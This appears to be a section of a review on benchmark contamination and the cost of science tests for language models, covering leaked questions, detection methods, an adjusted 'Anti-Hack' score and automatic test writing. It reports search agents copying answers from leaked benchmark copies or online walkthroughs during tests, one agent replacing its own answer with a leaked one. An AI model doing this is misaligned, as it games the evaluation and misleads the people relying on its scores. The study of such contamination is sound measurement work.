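In one project, models searched 1.37 million metal compounds for the one whose electrons respond most strongly to an electric field. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best compound within 100 suggestions, although every model had done poorly on questions about the properties of such compounds. Repeated feedback probably helped, since a model could use it to improve its suggestions without predicting each property accurately.

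Planning a complete synthesis gave the opposite result. Leading models did well on questions about single retrosynthetic steps but often failed to produce a valid route with several steps, and none outperformed traditional route-planning software. GPT-4o did best among the language models, ahead of the much newer GPT-5, which proposed longer routes and wrote more invalid SMILES strings. A score on specialised questions can therefore also mislead a chemist who needs to plan a whole route, if the questions test only single steps.

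## How test questions reach models and what that does to scores

Most of the tests described so far have public questions, so contamination could have distorted almost any of their scores. Recent studies have found very large leaks in a few models and small leaks in many others, but they mostly covered general tests.

### How the questions get in

The simplest way for test questions to reach a model is to be copied into its training text. Benchmark makers usually post their questions on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which host datasets and code. Other people repost them on blogs, forums and exam-preparation sites, and developers later collect those pages as training text. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are gated, meaning that users must accept conditions before downloading the files. But Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that third parties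 had posted open copies of both on Hugging Face.

Test questions can also reach a model in altered form. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that people build new training datasets from old test questions, and that a model trained on another model's output may pick up test material indirectly. Reworded questions can still raise scores. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased test questions reached GPT-4's level.

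Test material may also enter late in training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a November study by Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, gives evidence from coding tasks with hidden grading rules. When the team asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its output included at least one hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for the older Kimi K3. In a four-part harmony exercise, the output included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. Similar ranges might have come from a music textbook, so the difference between the two models is stronger evidence than this example.

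None of this shows whether a developer trained on a test on purpose, because overlooking a copy in a huge dataset would leave much the same traces. Developers can also raise a score without using the test questions, for example by training on close imitations of them, which the team calls benchmaxxing. On 89 coding tasks, small changes to the requirements or the starting code lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate from 84% to 68%, though some of that drop may be because the changed tasks were harder.

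Angulo and colleagues conclude that keeping a test set private blocks only the direct leak of its questions, and they describe other ways that training can inflate scores. A model may have read the documents from which experts wrote the questions. It may have trained on text that reports the discovery it is meant to predict, or have practised so many questions of the same pattern that it can skip the intended reasoning. They give the example of a private test in clinical genomics whose writers drew on published case reports, which are also in ordinary web crawls. Whether such exposure counts as contamination depends on what the test is claimed to measure, because having read the literature should raise a model's score on a test of knowledge but not on a test of reasoning.

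Models can also find answers online while they are being tested, which is called search-time contamination. In security tests by CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, OpenAI's GPT-5 copied answers from online walkthroughs. Models can also find answers in the test environment itself. CAISI once found that it had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file.

### What each detection method misses

Developers usually look for leaks by searching their training data for text that matches a test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one such search. The team's software looks for any run of eight tokens that also appears in a test question. It extends each match as far as possible and scores the overlap, giving rare phrases more weight. If the score is 0.85 or higher, the team deletes the whole document. The search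 found about 197,000 matches in 89,000 documents, a tiny share of the team's data. MMLU and MMLU-Pro made up 85% of the matches, and GPQA Diamond had none.

This search misses paraphrased or translated questions, as the team acknowledges. The team also scanned for 208 benchmarks but deleted matches for only 18. Humanity's Last Exam is not on the published list, although the report gives scores for it. Outsiders can seldom run such a search, because few developers release their training data as this team did.

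Some benchmark makers put a marker in their files, usually a long, unique string of characters. Developers can then remove any document that contains the marker from their training data, and a model that reproduces the marker was almost certainly trained on a marked document. But this works only if everyone who copies the file keeps the marker, and Han and colleagues found copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam with the marker deleted.

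Outsiders can also test the model directly. In a completion test, they give it the first half of a question and check whether it writes the second half word for word. Another method checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the test's exact wording. Neither method is conclusive, since a model may be able to infer the rest of a question from its first half, and some text is predictable even to a model that has never seen it. A model can also have memorised a question and still fail to reproduce it from a particular prompt.

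Comparing scores on original and reworded questions avoids some of these problems, because a model that knows the subject should do about equally well on both. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method on small Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After an adjustment for difficulty, those models scored 19 points higher on the original wording, while models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no gap. The adjustment was needed because rewording can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases for this reason. The comparison also missed every model trained on the paraphrases themselves, and only newly written questions exposed those models.

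New questions of the same kind are therefore a more convincing check, if they are equally hard. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a private replica of GSM8K on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%.

SciEval's generated physics questions were an early attempt to do this in science, but they were probably harder than the fixed ones. *SciEval* (2023), which introduced the test, reports that most models scored close to chance on them and that most were poor at calculation. GPT-4's drop from 65% on the fixed questions to 26% on the generated ones therefore probably overstates the effect of leaks. If memory alone explained the drop, GPT-4 would have had almost no ability to solve such problems, but it scored 39% on GPQA, whose harder questions were new at the time.

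Generated questions can also leave part of the problem in place, because practice on a type of question still helps when the numbers change. Fodor cites an estimate that familiarity with the task type raised GPT-3 models' scores on older benchmarks by about 20 points compared with newer ones.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well models predict newly published text, including scientific papers, instead of asking them questions. Across 80 models, those that predicted technical text better tended to score higher on MMLU (absolute rank correlation 0.88). If a model scores much higher on MMLU than its predictions of new text would suggest, it may have been trained on the test, though other differences in training could also explain the gap. Earlier copies of the new text may already have been in training data, as with DBench-Bio's papers.

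To prevent leaks rather than detect them, Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the internal numbers that a model computes when it reads a question, instead of the question itself. A model could produce an answer from those numbers, but developers would not have the text they need for ordinary training. The numbers are specific to one model, so the method depends on reliable ways to translate them for other models, which the team calls on researchers to develop.

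### Base models that recite test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides unusually direct evidence of leaks in training data. It examines four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The team gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with the correct answers, though none of this text was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often reproduced questions in the order of the test file, and on a programming test it also reproduced a typing error.

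The team counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all its options and the correct answer. The team ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but did not accept paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of each test that leaked under this rule.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tencent Hy3-preview | Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
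| GPQA, main set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
| SuperGPQA, 285 graduate disciplines | 0 | 0 | 0 | <0.1 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| HumanEval, programming | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

ERNIE reproduced 155 of GPQA's 448 main questions. The other three models reproduced none in full, but that doesn't prove they had never seen the test. MiMo wrote out about five of the questions (1.1%) without matching the answer options. The rates for different tests aren't fully comparable, because replies could run to 4,096 tokens on GPQA but only 256 on MMLU, which leaves room for far fewer questions.

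The K2-Horizon team found no trace of GPQA Diamond in a very large collection of web text and other data. This suggests that ERNIE's copy came from a dataset file or a training collection rather than ordinary web pages, but the study can't establish the source.

#### The Anti-Hack score

To show how much a score depends on leaked questions, the team calculates an Anti-Hack score:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to questions that did not leak / all questions

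The adjusted score counts every leaked question as wrong but keeps it in the total. In an ordinary run on GPQA's main set, ERNIE answered 265 of 448 questions correctly, or 59.2%. Of those 265, 118 were among the 155 leaked questions. Removing them leaves 147 correct answers, or 32.8% of the 448. ERNIE missed the other 37 leaked questions even though it had recited them with their answers, so a model doesn't always use what it has memorised.

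The 32.8% is deliberately low, because it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked question if it had never seen them. Random guessing on those 155 questions would have raised the score to about 41%. The 293 questions that did not leak give a better estimate. ERNIE answered 50% of them correctly, so if the leaked questions were equally hard, it would have scored about 50% without the leak, and the leak added about 9 points. The other three models scored between 48% and 51%, so ERNIE's lead on GPQA may come entirely from the leak. The 50% estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, and it is too high if ERNIE had memorised other questions that it didn't recite.

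For the same reason, a model's true ability can be lower than its Anti-Hack score. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with more thorough checks and sometimes different reference solutions. ERNIE recited 99% of the HumanEval+ questions but matched the reference solution on only 6%, so its Anti-Hack score there is 6 points below its original score. But it had memorised working solutions to nearly all the same problems from HumanEval, so its true ability may well be lower than that.

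The rule can also lower a model's score for questions that didn't leak. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, contains pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that reads one can write the other. The team says these matches are not evidence of leaks but still deducts points for them. These deductions account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek loses on average across the 20 tests.

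### When leaks change the ranking

Across all 20 tests, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to an Anti-Hack score of 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The fall to last place mostly reflects the scoring rule. ERNIE would still have the highest average if it had earned about 70% of the deducted points without seeing the questions. About three-quarters of the deducted points come from OpenBookQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, on which DeepSeek scored 96%, 84% and 76% with few or no leaks. A model of similar ability to DeepSeek would probably have earned most of those points without leaks.

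On GPQA, by contrast, the leak probably changed the ranking, because it turned a rough four-way tie into an 8-point lead. When models are close in ability, a few points from another source can decide their order, as in the earlier comparison of general and specialised scores.

Xiao and Cheng found that leaks rarely change how models rank. They compared the rankings of 47 older public models, including Llama 2 and 3 and Qwen 1.5, on the original questions from four general benchmarks and on paraphrases of them. The correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972. Leaks that raise every model's score by a similar amount leave the ranking unchanged. A simulation suggested that half the models would need an advantage of about 16 points on the affected questions before the ranking changed much.

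The method could detect badly contaminated models. Xiao and Cheng added the deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, and two groups of them fell by 10 and 17 places when the team switched to paraphrases. The team found only three clear cases of an unusual advantage among 188 combinations of public model and benchmark. The largest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat's 16-point advantage on GSM8K.

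These results are reassuring about the rankings of that generation of models, but they don't carry over easily to current ones. ERNIE's leaks are much larger than any Xiao and Cheng report for public models, and none of their four benchmarks is a specialised science test. Xiao and Cheng also warn that later training can hide memorisation from this kind of comparison. Even if the ranking is right, an inflated score misleads anyone who wants to know how many questions of a given kind a model can answer.

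### Answers found during the test

In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI studied search-time contamination in three Perplexity search agents. They recorded every page the agents retrieved and counted a question as affected if one of the pages was a Hugging Face copy of the test. This happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In some cases, an agent calculated its own answer and then replaced it with the one from the copy.

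The affected questions might simply have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies raised the whole exam score by about half a point (0.034 × 15). Han and colleagues argue that even small differences matter when leading models have similar scores. That is true for claims about first place, but half a point is well within the exam's chance error.

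Other pages may have leaked answers too. When the team restricted the agents to pages dated before the exam's release, they scored lower than with unrestricted search. Later pages may contain leaked answers or legitimate new information, and the filter relied on incomplete dates, so the size of the leak is uncertain. The team's check looked only for certain names in Hugging Face addresses, so it would have missed copies on other sites.

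On GPQA, the agents retrieved a copy in 2–4% of attempts, but those attempts were no more accurate than the rest. Total scores barely changed when the team turned off web search. The models could apparently answer most of these questions without it, though the experiment can't show whether they knew the science or had memorised the answers. One agent did worse on its affected questions when the team blocked Hugging Face, so the copies had some effect, but too small a one to change the total noticeably.

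#### Six medical tests in 2026

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted retrieved pages into those that only pointed to a benchmark, those with only the question, and those with both the question and its answer. A language model judged whether the answer was present. On one test, it found 83% of the cases that human reviewers had identified, with no false positives.

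Most of the experiments used Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent. The table gives the share of questions for which the agent found an explicit answer, calculated from the team's counts.

| Test | Released | Questions used | Answer found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 24.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 2020 | 544 | 7.7 |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 3.0 |
| MedQA | 2021 | 1,273 | 2.7 |
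| Humanity's Last Exam, selected questions | 2025 | 149 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 0.9 |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which many study sites reproduce. The agent answered 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 85% of the others. If both groups were equally hard, the leaks raised its score by about 2.4 points. Web search as a whole raised the score by 15 points, so most of the gain must have come from legitimate research or from leaks that the detector missed.

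Wang and colleagues report that contamination can raise scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on the 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no suspicious web addresses (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. With only 77 questions in the smaller group, chance or a difference in difficulty could explain the rest.

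Exposure depends heavily on the search system. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. Valyu's agent, which searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did so for none. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database, Valyu's exposure rate was 78%. A high rate doesn't necessarily raise scores much, however. Gemini scored 97% on the 100 MedQA questions without web search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it.

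Han and colleagues found in 2025 that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Gemini's MedQA result shows that avoiding one site is not enough. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and publishing the agents' searches. Scores would then be easier to compare, but they would no longer measure how well an agent searches the open web, which many scientists would want to know.

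### Are specialised tests more exposed?

General tests are probably more exposed to plain copying. More people use them, so more people repost their questions, and MMLU and MMLU-Pro dominated the matches in K2-Horizon's training data. Older tests have also had more time to spread. GPQA is older and better known than SuperGPQA, which may be why ERNIE reproduced so much more of it. But neither popularity nor age reliably predicts exposure on its own. Tongyi's agent found answers for nine times as large a share of MedMCQA as of the slightly older MedQA.

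Developers may clean their training data only for the benchmarks they plan to report, as the K2-Horizon team did. If a specialised test, such as one in chemistry, is not among them, any copies will stay in the data. Experts also often take questions for specialised tests from published papers, textbooks or past exams, as they did for parts of ChemBench and ChemPro. Angulo and colleagues consider such exposure endemic in expert fields, where reliable answers usually come from public documents.

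Each leaked question also raises the score more on a small test. Suppose a model has memorised ten of a test's questions and would otherwise have got half of them right. The leak adds 12.5 percentage points to its score on ChemBench's 40 technical chemistry questions, but only 0.2 on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

Questions from both general and specialised tests can leak to models when they are hosted publicly. Specialised tests range from the fully public LABBench2 to SecureBio's restricted virology questions. Withholding some questions, as LAB-Bench does, helps outsiders judge leaks only if someone publishes how models' scores on those questions compare with their scores on the public ones.

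There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger. None of the 20 tests in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is an expert test of a single science. The medical tests come closest, but their rates range from less than half that of Humanity's Last Exam to about 12 times as high, so they don't support a general rule. The paper's code is public, and running it on ChemBench and LABBench2 with the same four base models would allow a direct comparison with GPQA.

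## What it costs to write, check and replace a test

Most of the cost of a science test is experts' time. The makers need people to write the questions, other people to check them independently, and more time to correct the errors that turn up after release. When the test no longer separates the best models, someone has to write a new one. Testers also pay each time they run a model, but that cost depends on how many models they test. Leaving it out, the average cost of a test is

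yearly cost = (writing + checking + corrections) / years of useful life

In an invented example, a test of 500 questions costs $300 per question to write and $200 per question to check, or $250,000 in total. If it needs no corrections and stays useful for two years, it costs $125,000 a year. Covering ten fields in the same depth costs $1.25 million a year. If a fifth of the questions in one field later need repairs at $400 each, that field's yearly cost rises to $145,000.

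Spreading the 500 questions over all ten fields would keep the cost at $125,000, but each field would have only 50. For a model that scores 50%, the standard error in one field would be 7.1 points instead of 2.2.

### Writing and checking

The published figures cover different parts of the work, and three of the tests in the table are not science tests. GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, FrontierMath covers mathematics, and MRMR tests how well software finds relevant documents.

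| Test | What the figure covers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, all questions collected | Writing and checking | $220 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes for writers | $200 |
| FrontierMath | Advertised payment to writers | $300–1,000 |
| GDPval | Reviewers' time, estimated by outsiders | $429 |
| CritPt | Experts' time, at an assumed $100 an hour | Over $4,000 |
| MRMR | Labelling and validating questions | About $1.60 |

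Each GPQA question took two paid hours: roughly half an hour for the writer, half an hour for the two experts who checked the answer, and an hour for the three non-experts. Checking therefore took about three times as long as writing. The non-experts' hour was spent showing that they couldn't find the answer, and a test that only needs a reliable answer key could skip it.

For CritPt, Zhu and colleagues report more than 40 expert hours per challenge, or over 2,800 hours in total. They don't mention payments when describing how they built the test, so the dollar figure is only a value assigned to those hours. Contributors had to submit solutions that were often more detailed than a journal paper, and the most complex challenges went through up to ten rounds of revision.

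TheoPhysEval's contributors often saved time by altering problems from their own papers. Chandra and colleagues point out that contributors could reuse their existing code or calculations, whereas anyone else would have to reconstruct them first. Such questions therefore take less time to write than to check independently. FrontierScience's Research questions also take a long time to check. Wang and colleagues expect a solver to need three to five hours per question, which would cost $300–500 at $100 an hour.

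*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that reviewing GDPval's tasks cost about $566,000. It multiplies 1,320 tasks by five reviews each, 109 minutes per review and the usual wage in each occupation. The estimate is rough because the 109 minutes is actually the time people took to review a model's answer. Including the time spent drafting tasks would raise the total, but GDPval's makers publish no figure for it.

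The FrontierMath range is weaker evidence, since it comes from job postings described in a forum comment on flying buttress's page. The low figure in *MRMR* (2025) comes from a base rate of $7 an hour and 14 minutes' work per question. Its annotators started with a question, an answer and an AI-generated explanation, so they did much less than a GPQA writer.

### Running the test

Running a short-answer test is usually cheap, but the cost rises with the length of the replies. GPQA Diamond costs $18 or less per model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 to run OpenAI's o1 on seven popular benchmarks. o1 produced 44 million tokens, eight times as many as GPT-4o.

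Tests in which an agent carries out a long task cost much more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on each of nine agent benchmarks. Running each model eight times on each benchmark, to see how reliable the agents are, would cost about $320,000.

Testers can often save money by using fewer questions. The same article describes cutting the computation for HELM, a broad suite of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while leaving the ranking of models nearly unchanged. Another team cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The savings for agent benchmarks are smaller, at a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

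Shortening MMLU to a hundred questions works for a total score but not for a specialist's purposes. The test covers 57 subjects, so a hundred questions leave an average of fewer than two per subject and provide almost no information about a model's performance in chemistry or genetics.

### Correcting errors

Ansari and colleagues reduced the work on four of their six physics tests by reviewing only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they had to review 98 of the 202 text-only questions. They attributed the failure to the question or its key in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. If they were right, at least 43% of these physics questions are faulty, well above earlier estimates for the whole exam. The true share could be higher, because the method misses any question where the model's answer matched a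 wrong key.

Some errors take much less work to fix than others. On two of the other tests, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the grading program was at fault in 88 of the 130 cases reviewed. In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, where P is the weight of a ball. The model answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, but the program gave it no credit. A better grader can fix many such cases at once, whereas correcting a wrong answer key takes a specialist.

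A Yale University fund and a gift from the trading firm Jump Trading paid for the audit, but the team still could not find enough specialists to review all of CritPt. Few people can check such questions, and funding helps only if they have time to do it.

### How long a test stays useful

A test's yearly cost depends as much on how long it stays useful as on its price. Akhtar and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how long tests stay useful. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable results. They then added other tests, partly to include more languages and formats. The final 60 include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam but not ChemBench, LAB-Bench or CritPt.

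Their saturation index uses the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, both written as fractions:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

index = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

An index near 1 means the top five scores are very close together relative to the error, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. Saturation also requires scores near the maximum, but the index doesn't measure this because the team uses the best observed score in place of the maximum. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%.

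The formula also divides by √n, where the usual standard error would divide by n. The team did this so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results, but it means that a test with 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. The effect on GPQA Diamond is large. The paper lists top-five scores from 87.7% down to 82.9%. With 198 questions, SE is 0.133, R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88, which is high. With the usual standard error, the index would be 0.16, which the team's scale calls low. (The paper gives the test 564 questions by mistake, but the index is still high with that number.)

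The finding that 29 of the 60 benchmarks are highly saturated depends heavily on the choice of formula. When the team switched to the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation category.

#### Age, hidden questions and expert writing

Of the tests released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, although age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed all the factors together. The study measured each test only once, so it can't show how long a typical test lasts. But with so many recent tests already saturated, even on a generous definition, the two-year life in the invented example is not especially pessimistic.

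The study's four private tests are too few to show whether hiding the questions extends a test's life. Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones, which is modest evidence that expert writing makes a test last longer, but the crowdsourced tests were older overall, and experts may simply write harder questions. The study also doesn't show how many years expert writing might add. If expert work doubles the price of a test, the test has to last twice as long to cost the same per year.

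### Can programs write the tests?

Generating a test automatically can cost much less. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, cost $1,611 in model calls for 144 tasks, or about $11 each. *OKBench* (2025) generates and checks 2,350 multiple-choice questions on the day's news for $4.21, using the same model for both jobs. At $11 a question, a new 500-question test every month would cost about $67,000 a year. That is roughly half as much as the expert-written test in the example, though the saving is real only if the cheaper test measures the same thing.

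#### A test made from research papers

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, describe a program that turns a collection of papers into a test without people or another language model writing any questions. It works in four steps:

1. The program extracts about 300 key terms from the abstracts, such as "reinforcement learning", and merges near-duplicates.
2. It finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each key term.
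3. It lists words that are common in those sentences, leaving out words that are common across the whole field.
4. It cuts each sentence off just before one of the listed words, and the model has to predict that word.

For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the expected next word is "Replay". The score is based on how high the expected word ranks among the words or word pieces the model could produce next. If the model's third choice is correct, the rank is 3. The program averages these ranks after dropping the highest and lowest fifth.

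To validate the method, the team took 281 similar prompts from the textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* and tested six models on both sets. The models' average ranks on the two sets had a correlation of 0.99. Fisher's method gives a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.999, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only six models.

The bigger problem is that the two tests are so similar. Both ask for the next word in a sentence about machine learning, and the team had developed the program on papers from that field. The other three fields were economics, the physics of social systems, and population biology, none of which depends mainly on laboratory work. The team had no expert test for them and used prompts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote from the program's own key terms.

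A model can learn that "polymerase" often precedes "chain reaction" and still design useless primers. Much of what a laboratory scientist knows concerns spectra, structures, faulty procedures and unexpected results, and a missing-word test covers very little of this. The models tested were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's ranking of possible next words, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

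Sharma and colleagues have better evidence that the test detects knowledge of a field. They gave copies of one model extra training on different subjects, and the copies trained on subjects close to artificial intelligence did better on the artificial intelligence test. This makes the method useful for tracking what a model learns in training. Repeating the experiment with laboratory protocols, and scoring it against questions that biologists wrote, would show whether the method also works for biology.

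The team says that building a test from new papers eliminates contamination, but its own experiments used papers from RedPajama, a public collection made for training language models. The models may therefore have seen the exact sentences.

#### YourBench

*YourBench* (2025) generates ordinary questions from any documents a user supplies. Several language models write the questions and answers, and must quote the source for each answer. A program discards a question if its quotations don't closely match the document. This catches invented quotations, but not answers that draw a wrong conclusion from a real quotation. The program then groups near-identical questions and keeps one from each group.

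Twenty trained annotators rated 2,000 model-written questions, with three ratings per question, and judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. At that rate, a 500-question test would contain about 75 unsuitable questions. The share of valid questions varied by model and reached 96% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

The team also used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to imitate seven MMLU subjects, including astronomy and anatomy, for less than $15 in total. It reports a perfect rank correlation between the models' average scores on the imitation and the original, although it counts seven averages and tested eight models. The correlation was only 0.30 when it compared each model's score in each subject separately.

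That lower figure matters more to someone who wants a test of one subject, but it doesn't directly show how well YourBench ranks models within a subject. If the new astronomy questions were unusually hard and the anatomy questions unusually easy, the correlation would fall even if the models stayed in the same order in each subject. A rank correlation for each subject would show whether that order holds. For now, the perfect correlation supports using YourBench to compare models broadly, which many existing tests already do.

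#### Programs write, experts check

Other automatic systems have similar gaps in checking. SciCustom's reused questions were sometimes off-topic, and DBench-Bio's monthly checks don't cover whether an answer is correct. A cheaper compromise is to have a model write the questions and pay experts to check them.

*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) describes a test for a biomedical search product. Three experts with PhD-level training reviewed 180 machine-written questions. They left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, edited the answers to 14 and dropped one. Without this review, about 8% of the questions would have gone out with an answer that an expert wanted to change or a defect serious enough to drop the question. The experts saw the proposed answers and evidence while reviewing, so they may have missed errors they would have found by answering the questions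 themselves.

If each question in the invented example cost $11 to write instead of $300, and still cost $200 to check, the yearly cost would fall from $125,000 to about $53,000. Checking would then make up 95% of the total.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table includes people who gave time or money. "Unknown" means there is no error rate to compare, not that a test has few errors.

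| Test | Questions | Fields | Writers | Access | Known errors | Saturated? | Who has paid for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Biology, chemistry, physics | Paid specialists | Public | Perhaps 8% | Within 3 years | No full specialist review |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Over 100 subjects | Nearly 1,000 contributors | Public, plus private sets | 15–29%; 43% in physics | Not by October 2026 | Organisers, FutureHouse, Alibaba, Yale |
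| ChemBench | 2,788 | Chemistry | Mainly one research group | Public | Unknown | Unclear | The group and volunteers |
| LAB-Bench | 2,457 | Biology | FutureHouse | 80% public | Unknown | Partly, within 2 years | Makers wrote a successor |
| LifeSciBench | 750 | Life sciences | 173 industry scientists | At least partly public | Unknown | Not yet | OpenAI, before release |
| CritPt | 71 | Physics | Over 50 physicists | Answers private | 21 of 56 reviewed | Nearly, within a year, once corrected | Yale, Anthropic, the makers |
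| TheoPhysEval | 50 | Theoretical physics | Invited specialists | Public after testing | Several, now fixed | At release | Contributors |

Humanity's Last Exam has some of the highest known error rates in the table, partly because it has had the most outside reviewers. Outsiders check tests that appear in prominent rankings. Broad tests appear in them more often, but CritPt, a physics test in Artificial Analysis' index, attracted two outside audits too. A specialised test that few people follow has to rely on its makers to find mistakes, so its errors may go uncorrected.

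Some of the outside money comes from companies whose models take the tests. These companies have a good reason to fix errors that lower their scores and much less reason to look for errors that raise them.

The table provides no evidence that specialised tests last longer than broad ones. The two physics tests reached or neared saturation fastest, and Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer than either. But errors in an answer key can keep a test looking difficult for years, which makes its useful life seem longer than it is. CritPt looked far from saturated until outsiders corrected it. The cost formula is therefore more accurate when a test's useful life is estimated from corrected scores.
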